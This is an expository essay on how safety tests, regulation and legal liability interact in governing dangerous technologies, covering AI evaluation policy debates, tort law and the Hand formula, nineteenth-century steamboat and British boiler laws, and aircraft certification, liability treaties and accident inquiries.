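# Safety testing and legal liability in governing dangerous technologies

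## What tests, regulators and courts each contribute to safety

Societies use the law to control dangerous technologies in two main ways. They can set rules in advance, usually backed by inspections and tests, or they can make whoever is responsible for harm pay for it afterwards. Lawyers call this duty to pay liability, and a court usually rules on it. A safety test is any planned measurement of how a product behaves or fails, by its maker or anyone else. Steam boilers, aircraft, medicines, chemicals and, more recently, artificial intelligence (AI) have all been subject to some mixture of tests, rules and lawsuits. People disagree about how these affect each other.

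The displacement claim is that an emphasis on testing crowds out liability rules, binding regulation and treaties. Experts and money are scarce, so effort that goes into tests does not go into drafting laws. Tests are also easy to agree on. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, attributes part of the political success of AI evaluations (safety tests of AI models) to their apparent neutrality and the light burden they place on industry. A government can point to its testing programme when asked to do more, and a firm can point to a good test result in court. Some critics think evaluations do more harm than good, including an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*.

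The opposing view, the evidence claim, is that tests supply the facts that courts, legislators and treaty parties need. It is hard to sue over a defect that nobody can demonstrate, or to set a legal limit on something that nobody can measure. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, concedes that AI evaluations are flawed in many ways but prefers them to policymaking without evidence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when AI companies are opaque about their testing, outsiders struggle to verify safety claims or establish who should be held liable when harm occurs. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, accept that evidence is irreplaceable but warn that if governments demand too much proof before regulating, they will systematically neglect some risks.

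The European Parliament had a version of this argument in October 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. The European Commission had proposed a directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrawn it in 2025. Socialist and Green members still wanted a liability law. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was already a full rulebook. That is close to displacement in practice, but it is not a clear case, because the AI Act contains much more than tests and the Commission had dropped the directive in a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive. The supporters of liability did not want less testing either. The Dutch Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that would also cover the testing and development of AI.

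### What a claimant has to prove

Most liability for accidents comes from tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. The most general tort is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. UCLA Law's *Torts Overview* (2023), a set of teaching slides, lists four elements that a claimant must prove: injury, duty, breach and causation.

A negligence claim first requires that the defendant owed a duty of care to this kind of claimant. Whitfield & Eddy's *New Duty and Causation Analysis* reproduces the rule in the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty of reasonable care. The Arizona Supreme Court rejected that approach in a case about secondary asbestos exposure, where the victim comes into contact with the dust without having worked with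 it. The court held that the plaintiff must prove a duty in every negligence case, and that the employer owed the public none in that case. Without a duty, the claim fails before the court considers what the employer knew or measured.

Breach is the failure to take the care that the law required. Risk alone is not breach. The AI policy group Fathom notes that driving at night is risky but not necessarily negligent, whereas driving well over the speed limit at night on a winding residential road could be. Courts weigh how likely the harm was, how bad it would be, and how burdensome the missing precaution would have been.

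Causation is the link between the breach and the harm, and for new technologies it can be the hardest element to prove. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) imagine a thief who uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never find out that AI was involved, let alone which system. Even if she does, a court may decide that the developer could not have foreseen the thief's conduct, which usually ends the claim. The last element is harm, and tort law handles injuries to people and damage to property better than harms such as election interference.

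Under strict liability, the claimant must prove causation and injury but not breach, so the defendant pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals, and are slow to add others.

Product liability focuses on the product rather than the maker's conduct. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026), the plaintiff must generally prove that the product had a defect in manufacture, design or warnings, and that the defect caused the injury. This is usually called strict liability, but van der Merwe and colleagues consider it a mixture of strict rules and rules that closely resemble negligence, in a balance that varies from state to state. Many American courts have limited product liability to tangible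 goods, though some recent decisions extend it to the design of an app or chatbot. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) defines software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

How a test report is useful in court depends on the liability rule. In a negligence case, the report is mostly evidence of what the maker knew, or ought to have known, when it decided against a precaution. In a product liability case, the report can help prove the defect itself. Under strict liability for a dangerous activity, good test results do not excuse the defendant, and the report is useful mainly for working out what caused the accident.

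### The burden of proof and the defendant's files

In a civil lawsuit, the claimant normally bears the burden of proof. In the United States, the claimant usually has to persuade the court that each element of the claim is more likely true than not, and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. Premarket approval places this burden on the manufacturer, whose product may not go on sale until an authority has accepted the evidence for it. An inconclusive test therefore helps a manufacturer in court but hurts its application for approval.

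The defendant holds most of the useful evidence. Mondaq's *Defective by Design* notes that manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people they injure, and that this has long held back claims, especially over sophisticated technology. American courts address this problem through discovery, which lets each side in a lawsuit demand relevant documents, such as internal test reports, and written answers from the other, and question witnesses under oath. A judge can punish a party that refuses.

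The new EU directive creates a narrower right. A claimant must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate, and with trade secrets protected. If the defendant fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect or causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely. The defendant may rebut any of these presumptions. The burden of proof formally stays with the claimant, but the maker has a strong reason to disclose evidence and to keep records showing that it met the rules.

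Society depends heavily on AI developers to find the risks of their own systems, but a developer that expects to be sued has a reason not to look for them. A court cannot order the disclosure of a test that nobody ran. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability but regards this problem as a serious flaw in relying on lawsuits alone. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation under which the state, or credibly neutral outside experts, would ensure that the risks are investigated.

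### Who does the testing

The maker is usually the first to test a product and knows the most about it. It has the design documents, can test early, and can change the product in response to the results. But it also wants the product to pass, chooses which tests to run, and often decides whether anyone else sees the results.

A paid third party, such as a commercial laboratory or an auditor, adds expertise and some independence. But the client chooses and pays the tester, and a laboratory with a reputation for failing products may lose business to one without. Even when no fee is involved, an outside evaluator still depends partly on the developer. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, needs the developer's permission to access an unreleased model.

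Unlike other testers, state testers can have the legal power to demand a sample, enter a factory or forbid a sale. But they often lack staff, money and familiarity with the newest products. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) names independence and resourcing as the two central problems for any institution that evaluates AI, and few testers seem to have plenty of both.

Buyers can also test a product if the seller lets them. Ho and his co-authors describe a law school that nearly licensed an AI product under terms forbidding any "test or review" of it. The school got the restriction removed at the last minute. For a US federal agency, such a restriction would conflict with White House procurement guidance, which tells agencies to preserve their ability to test the systems they buy for high-stakes use.

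### A test result is not yet a rule

A test yields a measurement, such as the pressure at which a valve opened or the share of hacking tasks a model completed. Someone with authority has to decide separately whether the valve may go on sale. A legislature can set a pass mark, a regulator can refuse a licence, a buyer can write a threshold into a contract, or a jury can decide that the maker should have acted on the result. Two countries can accept the same measurement and attach different consequences to it.

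In *The Standards Metaphor*, Abdu and Jacobs (2026) find that describing AI evaluations as "standards" is useful in some respects but tends to obscure important policy decisions. Manheim argues from decision theory that information has no formal value if it changes nobody's behaviour, so an evaluation needs a company policy or a legal requirement that fixes what follows from the result. Painter describes one such rule in *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, under which a dangerous-capability result above a threshold triggers stronger information security. Who sets the threshold and who can enforce it are legal and political questions.

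### The Hand formula

The best-known way of connecting a measured risk to a legal duty comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a Second Circuit case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* was moored in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Two men working from a tug adjusted its mooring lines badly, a group of six barges broke adrift, and a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C* below the waterline. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but nobody was aboard to notice the leak because the barge's attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the attendant's absence was the owner's fault.

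Hand reasoned that the owner's duty depended on three variables: the probability P that the barge would break away, the gravity L of the resulting injury, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L.$$

P was high because the harbour was crowded, the war had made it busier, and crews were constantly moving barges. The court held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, and left it to bear a third of the losses from the sinking. Hand put no figures into his formula, which he offered rather diffidently as a way to bring the idea "into relief".

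A numerical example shows how testing can change what counts as negligent under the formula. Suppose a $2 million safeguard would prevent an accident that would cause $300 million of damage. If the firm reasonably believes the chance of the accident is 0.5%, the expected loss is 0.005 × $300 million = $1.5 million. This is less than the cost of the safeguard, so omitting it is not negligent. If a test then shows that the chance is really 1%, the expected loss becomes $3 million and omitting the safeguard is negligent, even though the product has not changed. The threshold is a probability of about 0.67%, at which the expected loss equals the cost of the safeguard.

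The example assumes that the safeguard removes the risk completely. If it only halved a 1% risk, it would save an expected $1.5 million, and the firm could leave it out. A claimant may therefore need measurements of both the risk and how well the safeguard reduces it.

The formula also applies to the decision whether to test, because a test is itself a precaution. Suppose the test costs $100,000, and the firm sees a one in four chance that it will reveal a risk of 1% and a three in four chance that it will reveal a risk of a third of 1%, which average to the original 0.5%. Without the test, the firm fits no safeguard and the expected loss is $1.5 million. With the test, the firm spends $2 million on the safeguard if the risk is higher and accepts an expected loss of $1 million if it is lower, an average of $1.25 million. The test saves an average of $250,000 and costs $100,000, so skipping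 it is negligent too. This is harder to argue in a real trial, because the claimant has to persuade the court of what an unperformed test would probably have shown.

A court makes the comparison after an accident, when it must judge a past decision. Fathom sympathises with the juror who must decide whether an AI company chose its evaluations reasonably ten years earlier, in a field that has since changed greatly. A regulator can make the comparison beforehand and apply the answer to every firm at once, including firms too poor to pay for the damage they might do. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that regulators' rules go out of date and that the industry may come to influence the agency, whereas tort law covers new activities by default and spreads decisions over many courts. They conclude that tort should supplement regulation and fill the gap until it arrives, which is in the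 spirit of the economist Steven Shavell's 1984 comparison of the two.

### Four legal uses of a test

Testing's effect on liability depends heavily on how the law uses the test. A test can strengthen a claim, as in the first two uses below, or weaken or even abolish one.

- As evidence, a test helps a court decide how a product behaved, what its maker knew, or whether a precaution would have worked.
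- As a duty, a test is something the law orders a firm to do, on pain of a fine or the loss of a licence if it does not.
- As a defence, a passed test supports the argument that the firm took enough care, though American courts typically treat compliance with regulation as necessary but not sufficient unless a legislature has decided otherwise.
- As a replacement for a right to sue, an official approval that rests on tests closes the courtroom to some claims altogether, for example through pre-emption, the US doctrine by which federal law overrides state law.

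## Steam boilers from 1838: liability first, compulsory tests later

The first federal safety law in the United States dealt with steamboat boilers. From the 1820s until the railways arrived, steamboats were the main way to move goods and settlers along the Mississippi, the Ohio and their tributaries, and steamboat boilers exploded regularly. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) cites a count of 2,221 deaths between about 1818 and 1848, most of them on the western rivers. An explosion could also cause damage well beyond the boat. When the *Knoxville* blew up at a New Orleans wharf in December 1850, one of its boilers flew through the cabin of a neighbouring steamer and landed in the ladies' cabin of another.

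*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) reports that most explosions happened at or near docks. The pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped whenever the boat stopped, but the crew kept the fire going to save time on departure. The water level then fell, and the fire overheated and weakened the exposed metal. Engineers knew from experience that low water was linked to explosions, but not why.

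### The Franklin Institute experiments

In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* near Memphis killed at least 40 people, and the House of Representatives told the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to investigate boiler accidents. Ingham paid for experiments at the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts. Historians consider this funding the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache, a professor of natural philosophy, ran the experiments, which included blowing up boilers in a quarry outside the city.

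The team showed that water in a hot boiler did not split into hydrogen and oxygen, contradicting a popular theory that boilers burst when this hydrogen exploded. When they injected water into a boiler full of very hot, dry steam, the pressure fell, and it fell further the more water they injected. According to another theory, the water should have flashed into high-pressure vapour and burst the boiler. The team also showed that a boiler could explode without any sudden rise in pressure. This made weak or overheated metal a more plausible cause than some mysterious event inside the boiler.

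The Institute's report influenced Congress but reached few of the people who ran boilers. It appeared in the Institute's journal and had a separate print run of 500 copies. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in a report with a print run of 10,000.

The first federal law did not require a pressure test for boilers. France already tested boilers this way, much as gunmakers tested gun barrels, and a committee that Philadelphia set up in 1824 had recommended doing the same.

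### The Act of 1838

In April 1838 the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. In July the U.S. Congress passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which relied heavily on the courts. Under Section 13, if someone sued a steamboat owner over a burst boiler, collapsed flue or other injurious escape of steam, the accident itself was "full prima facie evidence" of negligence until the owner showed there had been none. Prima facie evidence is enough to win unless the other side answers it. The claimant still had to prove an injury and its cause, but the owner now had to disprove negligence, much as a manufacturer must rebut a presumed defect under the new European directive. Under Section 12, crew members whose negligence killed someone on board were guilty of manslaughter and faced up to ten years' hard labour.

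The Act also required a boiler inspection every six months. A federal district judge appointed the inspectors when an owner or master applied. The owner paid each inspector five dollars per inspection, which Langlois and colleagues note was the inspectors' only income from the work. Inspectors had to examine the boiler thoroughly and state whether, in their opinion, it was "sound and fit for use". The Act specified no test, pressure limit or criteria for that opinion. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent, and even a careful visual inspection was close to useless without a pressure test.

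Courts enforced section 13. In *Bradley v. Northern Transportation Co*, a boiler explosion had killed a ship's cook named Murphy, and the administrator of his estate sued. The company admitted the explosion and the death but disputed negligence. The trial judge told the jury that the plaintiff had to prove his case by a preponderance of the testimony, which is the normal rule. Ohio's highest court held that this instruction was wrong and ordered a new trial. Under section 13, the plaintiff should win if there was no evidence about negligence beyond the explosion itself, or if the evidence was evenly balanced.

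Owners could also be held liable when a boiler had passed inspection. In June 1851 a boiler flue exploded on the *New World* on its way from Sacramento to San Francisco and scalded a former waiter of the boat who was travelling free. A state inspector had allowed the boiler 40 pounds of pressure per square inch and a federal inspector 35, and neither had faulted its construction. Two of the crew testified that it was carrying only 23 pounds. In *Steamboat New World et al. v. King*, the U.S. Supreme Court found that the boat had been racing a rival, did not believe the figure of 23 pounds, and held that the owners had failed to rebut the presumption of negligence. The inspectors had certified how much pressure the boiler could safely carry, but the decision depended on how the crew had used it. The Court upheld damages of $2,500.

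Such cases were rare, which Langlois and colleagues attribute partly to attitudes at the time and partly to owners being judgment-proof, meaning they could not pay full damages for the harm they might cause. An easier burden of proof helps a plaintiff little if the explosion has destroyed the owner's main asset.

### The Act of 1852

Congress tried again in August 1852 and created a proper inspection service. The President appointed nine supervising inspectors, each paid $1,500 a year. In each listed district, the chief customs officer, the supervising inspector and the federal district judge chose two local inspectors, one for hulls and one for boilers, subject to the Treasury Secretary's approval. Local salaries ranged from $200 in Vermont to $2,000 in New York and New Orleans. The law still required owners to pay between $20 and $35 a year, depending on tonnage, although Langlois and colleagues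 describe the government as taking over the cost. These payments went to the Treasury, so an inspector's income no longer depended on the owner's goodwill, and an inspector who accepted anything extra lost his office.

The inspectors also licensed engineers and pilots for a year at a time, after looking into their character, knowledge and experience. They could revoke a licence for negligence, and anyone who employed an unlicensed engineer on a passenger steamer forfeited $100.

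The main test was hydrostatic. The inspector filled the boiler with water and raised the pressure. Water hardly compresses, so a boiler that fails during this test releases far less energy than one that fails when full of steam. The procedure for the high-pressure boilers of the western rivers was as follows.

1. The inspector started from a reference boiler: new, 42 inches in diameter, well made from inspected iron plate at least a quarter of an inch thick. Its maximum working pressure was 110 pounds per square inch.
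2. He compared the strength of the actual boiler with this reference and set its working pressure accordingly.
3. He applied a test pressure that exceeded the working pressure in the ratio of 165 to 110.
4. He examined the boiler, its valves, its gauges and its water supply. If he was satisfied, he and his colleague certified the vessel under oath and recorded the test pressure on the certificate.
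5. The crew could not load the safety valve beyond the working pressure he had allowed. Doing so deliberately was a crime.

The inspector repeated the test every year. The statute's ratio gives

$$p_{\text{test}} = \frac{165}{110}\,p_{\text{work}} = 1.5\,p_{\text{work}}.$$

The reference boiler therefore had to withstand 165 pounds, which was also the highest test pressure the Act allowed. The strength of a thin cylinder is inversely proportional to its diameter, so a boiler 48 inches across, made of the same plate, would have a working pressure of 110 × 42/48, or about 96 pounds, and a test pressure of about 144. Low-pressure boilers had a smaller margin because their working pressure was three quarters of the test pressure.

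A cold water test can expose bad iron or a weak seam, but it cannot show whether an engineer will let the water run low. The Act addressed that risk separately by requiring a water supply that worked whether or not the boat was moving, steam and water gauges, and plugs of an alloy that melted and released steam if the boiler became too hot. The Treasury promoted the Evans safety guard, which used the alloy, and had put it on hundreds of boats by 1855. But engineers called it "humbug", and Bernhardt describes how their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

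Enforcement was patchy too. *Scientific American* complained in *Steamboat Inspectors* that the New York inspectors were not strict enough with owners. On the western rivers, according to Bernhardt, inspectors were content if they could keep boats below 170 pounds, but boats usually ran at 175 to 200. Those pressures exceeded the highest test pressure in the Act, so the test gave these boats no safety margin.

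Liability remained in place alongside the new tests. Section 30 made the owner, the master and the vessel liable for the full damage to a passenger if it resulted from a failure to comply with the Act or from known defects in the steam apparatus or hull. An inspection could produce the evidence for a lawsuit. If an inspector notified the master of a defect in writing and the boat sailed anyway without a successful appeal, the master and owner were liable for any harm the defect caused to passengers.

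Langlois and colleagues write that the 1852 Act removed the presumption of negligence at the owners' request. This looks like a mistake, because the Act repealed only earlier provisions that were inconsistent with it and did not mention the presumption, and the Ohio court in *Bradley* treated section 13 as still in force. A federal court in Louisiana still took an explosion as prima facie evidence of negligence in *Posey v. Scoville and others* (1881). Workers had replaced a burnt plate in the boiler of the *Bonnie Lee* on the day it left New Orleans, and nobody tested the boiler afterwards. It exploded two days later and killed the boat's second clerk. The inspection law made breach easier to prove, because the judge held that both reason and a fair reading of that law required the same test for a repaired boiler as for a new one, and that failing to test it was negligent.

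### Did either Act make boilers safer?

Langlois and colleagues tried to measure the effect of the two Acts by combining a corrected list of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled each year from 1825 to 1860. Travel grew from about 50 million person-miles in 1825 to 2.8 billion in 1860, so raw counts of explosions are a poor measure of risk. The rate fell tenfold before the stricter law took effect, from 0.080 explosions per million person-miles in 1825 to 0.008 in 1852.

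Their main model explains the logarithm of the explosion rate $E$ in year $t$:

$$\ln E_t = a + b\,t + c\,\ln(\text{age}_t) + d\,\ln(\text{load}_t) + r\,D_t.$$

Here age is the average age of the fleet, load measures how crowded the boats were, and $D$ is 1 from 1853 to 1860 and 0 before. The coefficient $r$ measures any drop after the 1852 Act that the other variables don't explain. The estimate is −1.049, which means roughly 65% fewer explosions per person-mile, since $e^{-1.049}$ is about 0.35. For deaths the estimate is −1.755, or about 83% fewer, though the model fits deaths much less well. A similar variable for the 1838 Act was never statistically significant.

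They also estimated what would have happened without the 1852 Act by projecting the earlier trend forward. The projected rate for 1853 was 0.0095 per million person-miles and the actual rate was 0.0022, or about 5 explosions instead of 22. By 1860 the gap had narrowed to 6 explosions instead of about 10. The law seems to have sped up an improvement that would partly have happened without it.

One reason for caution is that better equipment spread in the years just before 1852, including glass water gauges and the "doctor pump", which fed the boiler even when the boat was stopped. The paper tested for an earlier drop by moving the start date to 1848 and 1850, and found no significant effect at either date. This supports dating the drop to 1852, but only eight years of data follow the law. The paper also tested whether one set of coefficients could fit the periods before and after the law.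 It reported a statistic of 5.31 against a critical value of 2.71, but this appears to rest on a sign error. The paper's own figures give about 3.9, which is still above the critical value. Bernhardt reads Denault's 1993 dissertation, the source of the data, as finding no proof that the inspection service reduced deaths and injuries.

The null result for 1838 is also less certain than it sounds. The explosion rate fell from an average of 0.0195 per million person-miles in 1831 to 1838 to 0.0093 in 1839 to 1852. The regression attributes this fall to the general trend, but the paper omits the version of the model that includes the 1838 Act, so readers cannot tell how large an effect that model could have missed.

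Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research may have done more for safety than federal regulation. The conjecture is reasonable because an owner who fears a lawsuit can only take the precautions he knows about. But the model contains no measure of research. Its time trend combines the effects of the Franklin Institute's findings with those of better ironwork, more experienced crews and changes in ownership.

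The 1838 Act is a poor test of liability without safety tests. It included inspections, although they were bad. More importantly, liability was weak in practice because there were few lawsuits and many owners were judgment-proof, so the episode does not show what liability would have achieved against owners with money or insurance. Testing alone also does not explain the success of the 1852 Act, which introduced licences, equipment rules, salaried inspectors and the hydrostatic test together. Many boats ran above their test pressure, so the other measures may deserve much of the credit.

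### Insurers and inquiries in Britain

Britain regulated passenger steamships in the 1850s but not factory boilers. Recorded deaths rose from 209 in the 1840s to 710 in the 1860s, according to *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* (Bartrip, 1980). Liability was weak because injured workers could seldom afford to sue, and the doctrine of common employment defeated their claims if a fellow worker's negligence had caused the accident.

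In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and a group of Manchester manufacturers founded an association to inspect its members' boilers, for a £2 entry fee and 30 shillings per boiler each year. Fairbairn wanted both to prevent explosions and to remove "any pretence for Government inspection". The association was a fairly pure case of displacement, and Bartrip thinks it almost certainly delayed government intervention.

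The association at first paid nothing if a boiler it had inspected burst. Customers disliked this, and from 1859 insurance companies offered inspection together with cover. An insurer that must pay for an explosion has good reason to inspect the boiler first. But many owners bought a nominal policy of perhaps £100 to get a cheap inspection, and with so little to lose, the insurer sometimes did not inspect. The policies also did not settle who would pay for dead and injured workers or passers-by. Since courts rarely made owners pay for those losses, insurers did not have to account for them in their premiums or inspections.

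The other weakness was limited coverage. By one estimate, independent inspectors covered fewer than 20,000 of at least 100,000 boilers in 1870. An insurer could refuse to renew the policy on a dangerous boiler but could not shut it down, and some owners kept using such boilers, occasionally with disastrous results.

A parliamentary committee considered compulsory inspection in 1871 and rejected it, partly because it feared that owners would feel less responsible for safety. It instead proposed stronger liability, under which the user of a burst boiler would have to prove that the cause was beyond his control, much as in the American Act of 1838. Bills to enact this proposal failed.

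Parliament eventually settled on investigating explosions. The *Boiler Explosions Act, 1882*, which survives in the Irish Statute Book, required an owner or user to report an explosion to the Board of Trade within 24 hours. The Board could then send an engineer to make a preliminary inquiry, or order a formal investigation by at least two commissioners, including an engineer and a lawyer. Section 6 gave the commissioners power to enter buildings, summon witnesses and demand documents, and required the Board to publish the reports. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the bill's sponsor hoped that inquiries would persuade owners to join the voluntary inspection associations. Trade unions supported the bill because an 1880 law had made employers liable for some injuries to workers, and they expected official inquiries to establish who had been negligent.

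The Board was lenient at first. By August 1889 it had held 336 preliminary inquiries and one formal investigation, and had never used its power to make a negligent owner pay the costs. According to Hansard, the responsible minister told Parliament that many inquiries had found someone to blame, but that discovering the cause had achieved the main object. The Board later became somewhat stricter. Moggridge's *Report to Board of Trade* lists 68 explosions and four formal investigations for 1913–14. Three of the investigations ended in orders to pay costs, totalling £780. Twenty-nine of the 68 explosions involved boilers under regular inspection, although in 14 of those the material of the boiler was not at fault. Explosions and deaths had passed their peak before the 1882 Act, so the inquiries are hard to credit with the decline. Stronger steel, better construction, private inspection and the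 1880 liability law are all possible causes.

### The boiler code of 1914

In the United States, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after the steamboat *Sultana* exploded. It inspected the boilers it insured, and Design World credits its inspectors with setting high standards for construction. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a code for testing boilers in 1884 and a much broader boiler code in 1914, with rules for materials, design, construction and inspection. The society is a private body, so its code became legally binding only where a state or city adopted it.

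## Aircraft from 1926: certification, accident inquiries and treaties

Congress regulated aviation much earlier in the technology's life than it had regulated steam, partly because the industry asked it to. President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), industry leaders had urged him to sign it because they believed the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action. The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, issue airworthiness certificates and investigate accidents. The first regulations followed on 31 December. Owners, pilots and mechanics who failed to apply for a licence in time faced a $500 fine, according to the FAA's *The First Federal Regulator for Aviation*.

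Steamboat inspectors tested boilers one at a time, but aircraft makers built many copies of one design, so the new regulations offered a single certificate for the design. *First Type Certificate*, a short official history, describes this certificate as open to manufacturers who built aeroplanes in quantity to an identical pattern. The first went to the Buhl Airster CA-3, a three-seat open biplane, on 29 March 1927. The *1938 Civil Aeronautics Act* provided for separate certificates for the type, its production and the airworthiness of each aircraft, and the United States still uses all three.

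### Type certification step by step

The maker and the FAA first settle which requirements the design must meet. These are normally the published standards in force when the maker applies for certification, plus special conditions for any feature those standards do not cover. The maker and the FAA also agree how the maker will show that the design meets each requirement, by calculation, laboratory test, flight test or inspection.

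The maker then does most of the testing and analysis. It builds a prototype, tests it on the ground and in the air, and submits the drawings, test reports and calculations to the FAA, whose staff review them and make any checks of their own they think necessary. The U.S. Supreme Court described this process in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), and its outline has changed little since. In one ground test, an airliner's structure must carry 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service for three seconds without failing. Congress chose the same ratio for testing steamboat boilers in 1852.

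Other requirements are beyond the reach of any test. FAA guidance has long held that a failure that would destroy an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft flying day and night would need about 114,000 years to accumulate that many. Makers therefore calculate the risk from the failure rates of components. If a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, a system that relies on it alone fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour. If the system fails only when two independent sensors fail in the same hour, the probability is

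$$10^{-5} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-10}.$$

The calculation also depends on how dangerous the failure would be, which depends on how quickly the pilots are likely to notice and correct it. An assumption about pilots' reactions can therefore determine whether one sensor is enough.

If the design passes, the FAA issues the type certificate. To mass-produce the aircraft, the maker also needs a production certificate, and must show that its quality control will ensure every aircraft matches the approved design. Each aircraft then needs its own airworthiness certificate before it enters service. A major design change requires further approval, with new tests.

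For as long as an aircraft type flies, its maker must report certain failures and defects to the FAA, and owners must maintain their aircraft. When a dangerous fault is found, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires owners to inspect or modify the aircraft or stop flying it. The FAA can therefore use evidence from service to reverse a finding that the original tests supported.

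In 1984 the FAA had fewer than 400 engineers for all this, so Congress let it delegate some of the work to qualified private people. They were typically the manufacturer's own employees, because they knew the design best. They applied the same rules as FAA staff, who might review their reports only briefly.

### Treaties on liability and on standards

Passengers crossed borders from the beginning, and a certificate did not settle who would pay them after a crash, or under which country's law. The Warsaw Convention, signed on 12 October 1929, settled these questions for international flights. It presumed the airline to be at fault if a passenger was killed or injured in an accident on board, or while boarding or leaving the aircraft. The airline could avoid liability only by proving that it had taken all necessary measures to avoid the damage, or that it could not have taken them. This was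 close to the steamboat rule of 1838, but the convention capped liability at 125,000 gold francs per passenger, about $8,300 after the dollar's devaluation in 1934. The cap did not apply if the airline was guilty of wilful misconduct or had not delivered a ticket.

The United States joined in 1934, according to *International Air Transportation* (1929), the official American print of the treaty. It later came to consider the cap far too low and gave notice in 1965 that it would leave. It withdrew the notice the next year, when airlines serving the country agreed to a limit of $75,000 and gave up the defence of having taken all necessary measures.

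Under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, each member state must recognise the airworthiness certificates of the state where an aircraft is registered, provided that the requirements for those certificates meet the convention's minimum standards. The convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization to set those standards. A state that departs from one must notify the organization, which then informs the other members. The convention is good evidence that testing can support a treaty. States could promise to accept each other's certificates because they had agreed on the minimum tests and inspections that each certificate required.

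The Montreal Convention of 1999 replaced the Warsaw rules for most international flights with two tiers of liability. In the first, the airline is strictly liable for a passenger's proven losses up to a limit that rises with inflation. Since 28 December 2024, the limit has been 151,880 special drawing rights (a unit based on a basket of currencies), or roughly $200,000. In the second, the airline must also pay for all losses above the limit unless it proves that neither it nor its agents were negligent, or that a third party alone was to blame. The passenger's own negligence can reduce the award in both tiers.

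If a crash costs a family $1 million, the airline owes about $200,000 however careful it was. It also owes the remaining $800,000 unless it can show, for example, that a hidden design defect was the sole cause. The family would then have to recover that part from the manufacturer under ordinary national law. Claimants must show that an "accident" caused the injury, and courts still disagree about what counts as one. In October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to clarify the term in a case about a 14-year-old who died of cardiac arrest on a flight, as Law360's *Justices Skip American Airlines Teen In-Flight Death Suit* reported.

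Certification therefore did not stop governments from agreeing on liability. They signed the Warsaw Convention less than three years after the first American type certificate. The later treaty was more generous to passengers, but the Warsaw cap protected young airlines as well as passengers. None of these conventions covers the manufacturer's liability for a defective design, where a claimant would most want the maker's test results.

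### Why accident inquiries avoid blame

The 1926 Act let the Commerce Department decide what to publish about a crash. Rosa (2018), in *Federal Accident Investigations*, describes how the department issued a few full reports on major disasters, then stopped because the industry disliked them. Officials argued that they could not compel witnesses to testify and that pilots would not talk if their words became public. They also feared that injured passengers would use the findings in lawsuits that could put companies out of business. In 1930 the assistant secretary in charge of aviation said that publication would help dishonest lawyers. Withholding safety findings partly to protect firms from liability is an unusually direct form of displacement.

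The policy broke down after a crash in 1931 killed Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. Under public pressure, investigators issued conflicting explanations, then had to retract them after discovering a mechanical defect in every Fokker F-10A, the model involved. The government withdrew the model from passenger service but did not tell the public why. In 1934 Congress required a public report on the probable cause of every fatal accident and gave investigators the power to summon witnesses. As a compromise, it barred the reports and the investigators' evidence from court.

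A version of that bar survives in section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, which now covers the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent agency that investigates American accidents. No part of an NTSB report about an accident can be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages arising from that accident.

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention applies a similar principle internationally. It makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and excludes apportioning blame or liability. It also protects witness statements and cockpit voice recordings, unless a designated authority decides that the benefits of disclosure outweigh the likely harm to future investigations. The reasoning is that a mechanic who expects his account to be used in a lawsuit will leave out details that the next crew may need. British trade unions, by contrast, had supported boiler inquiries because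 they hoped the inquiries would establish negligence.

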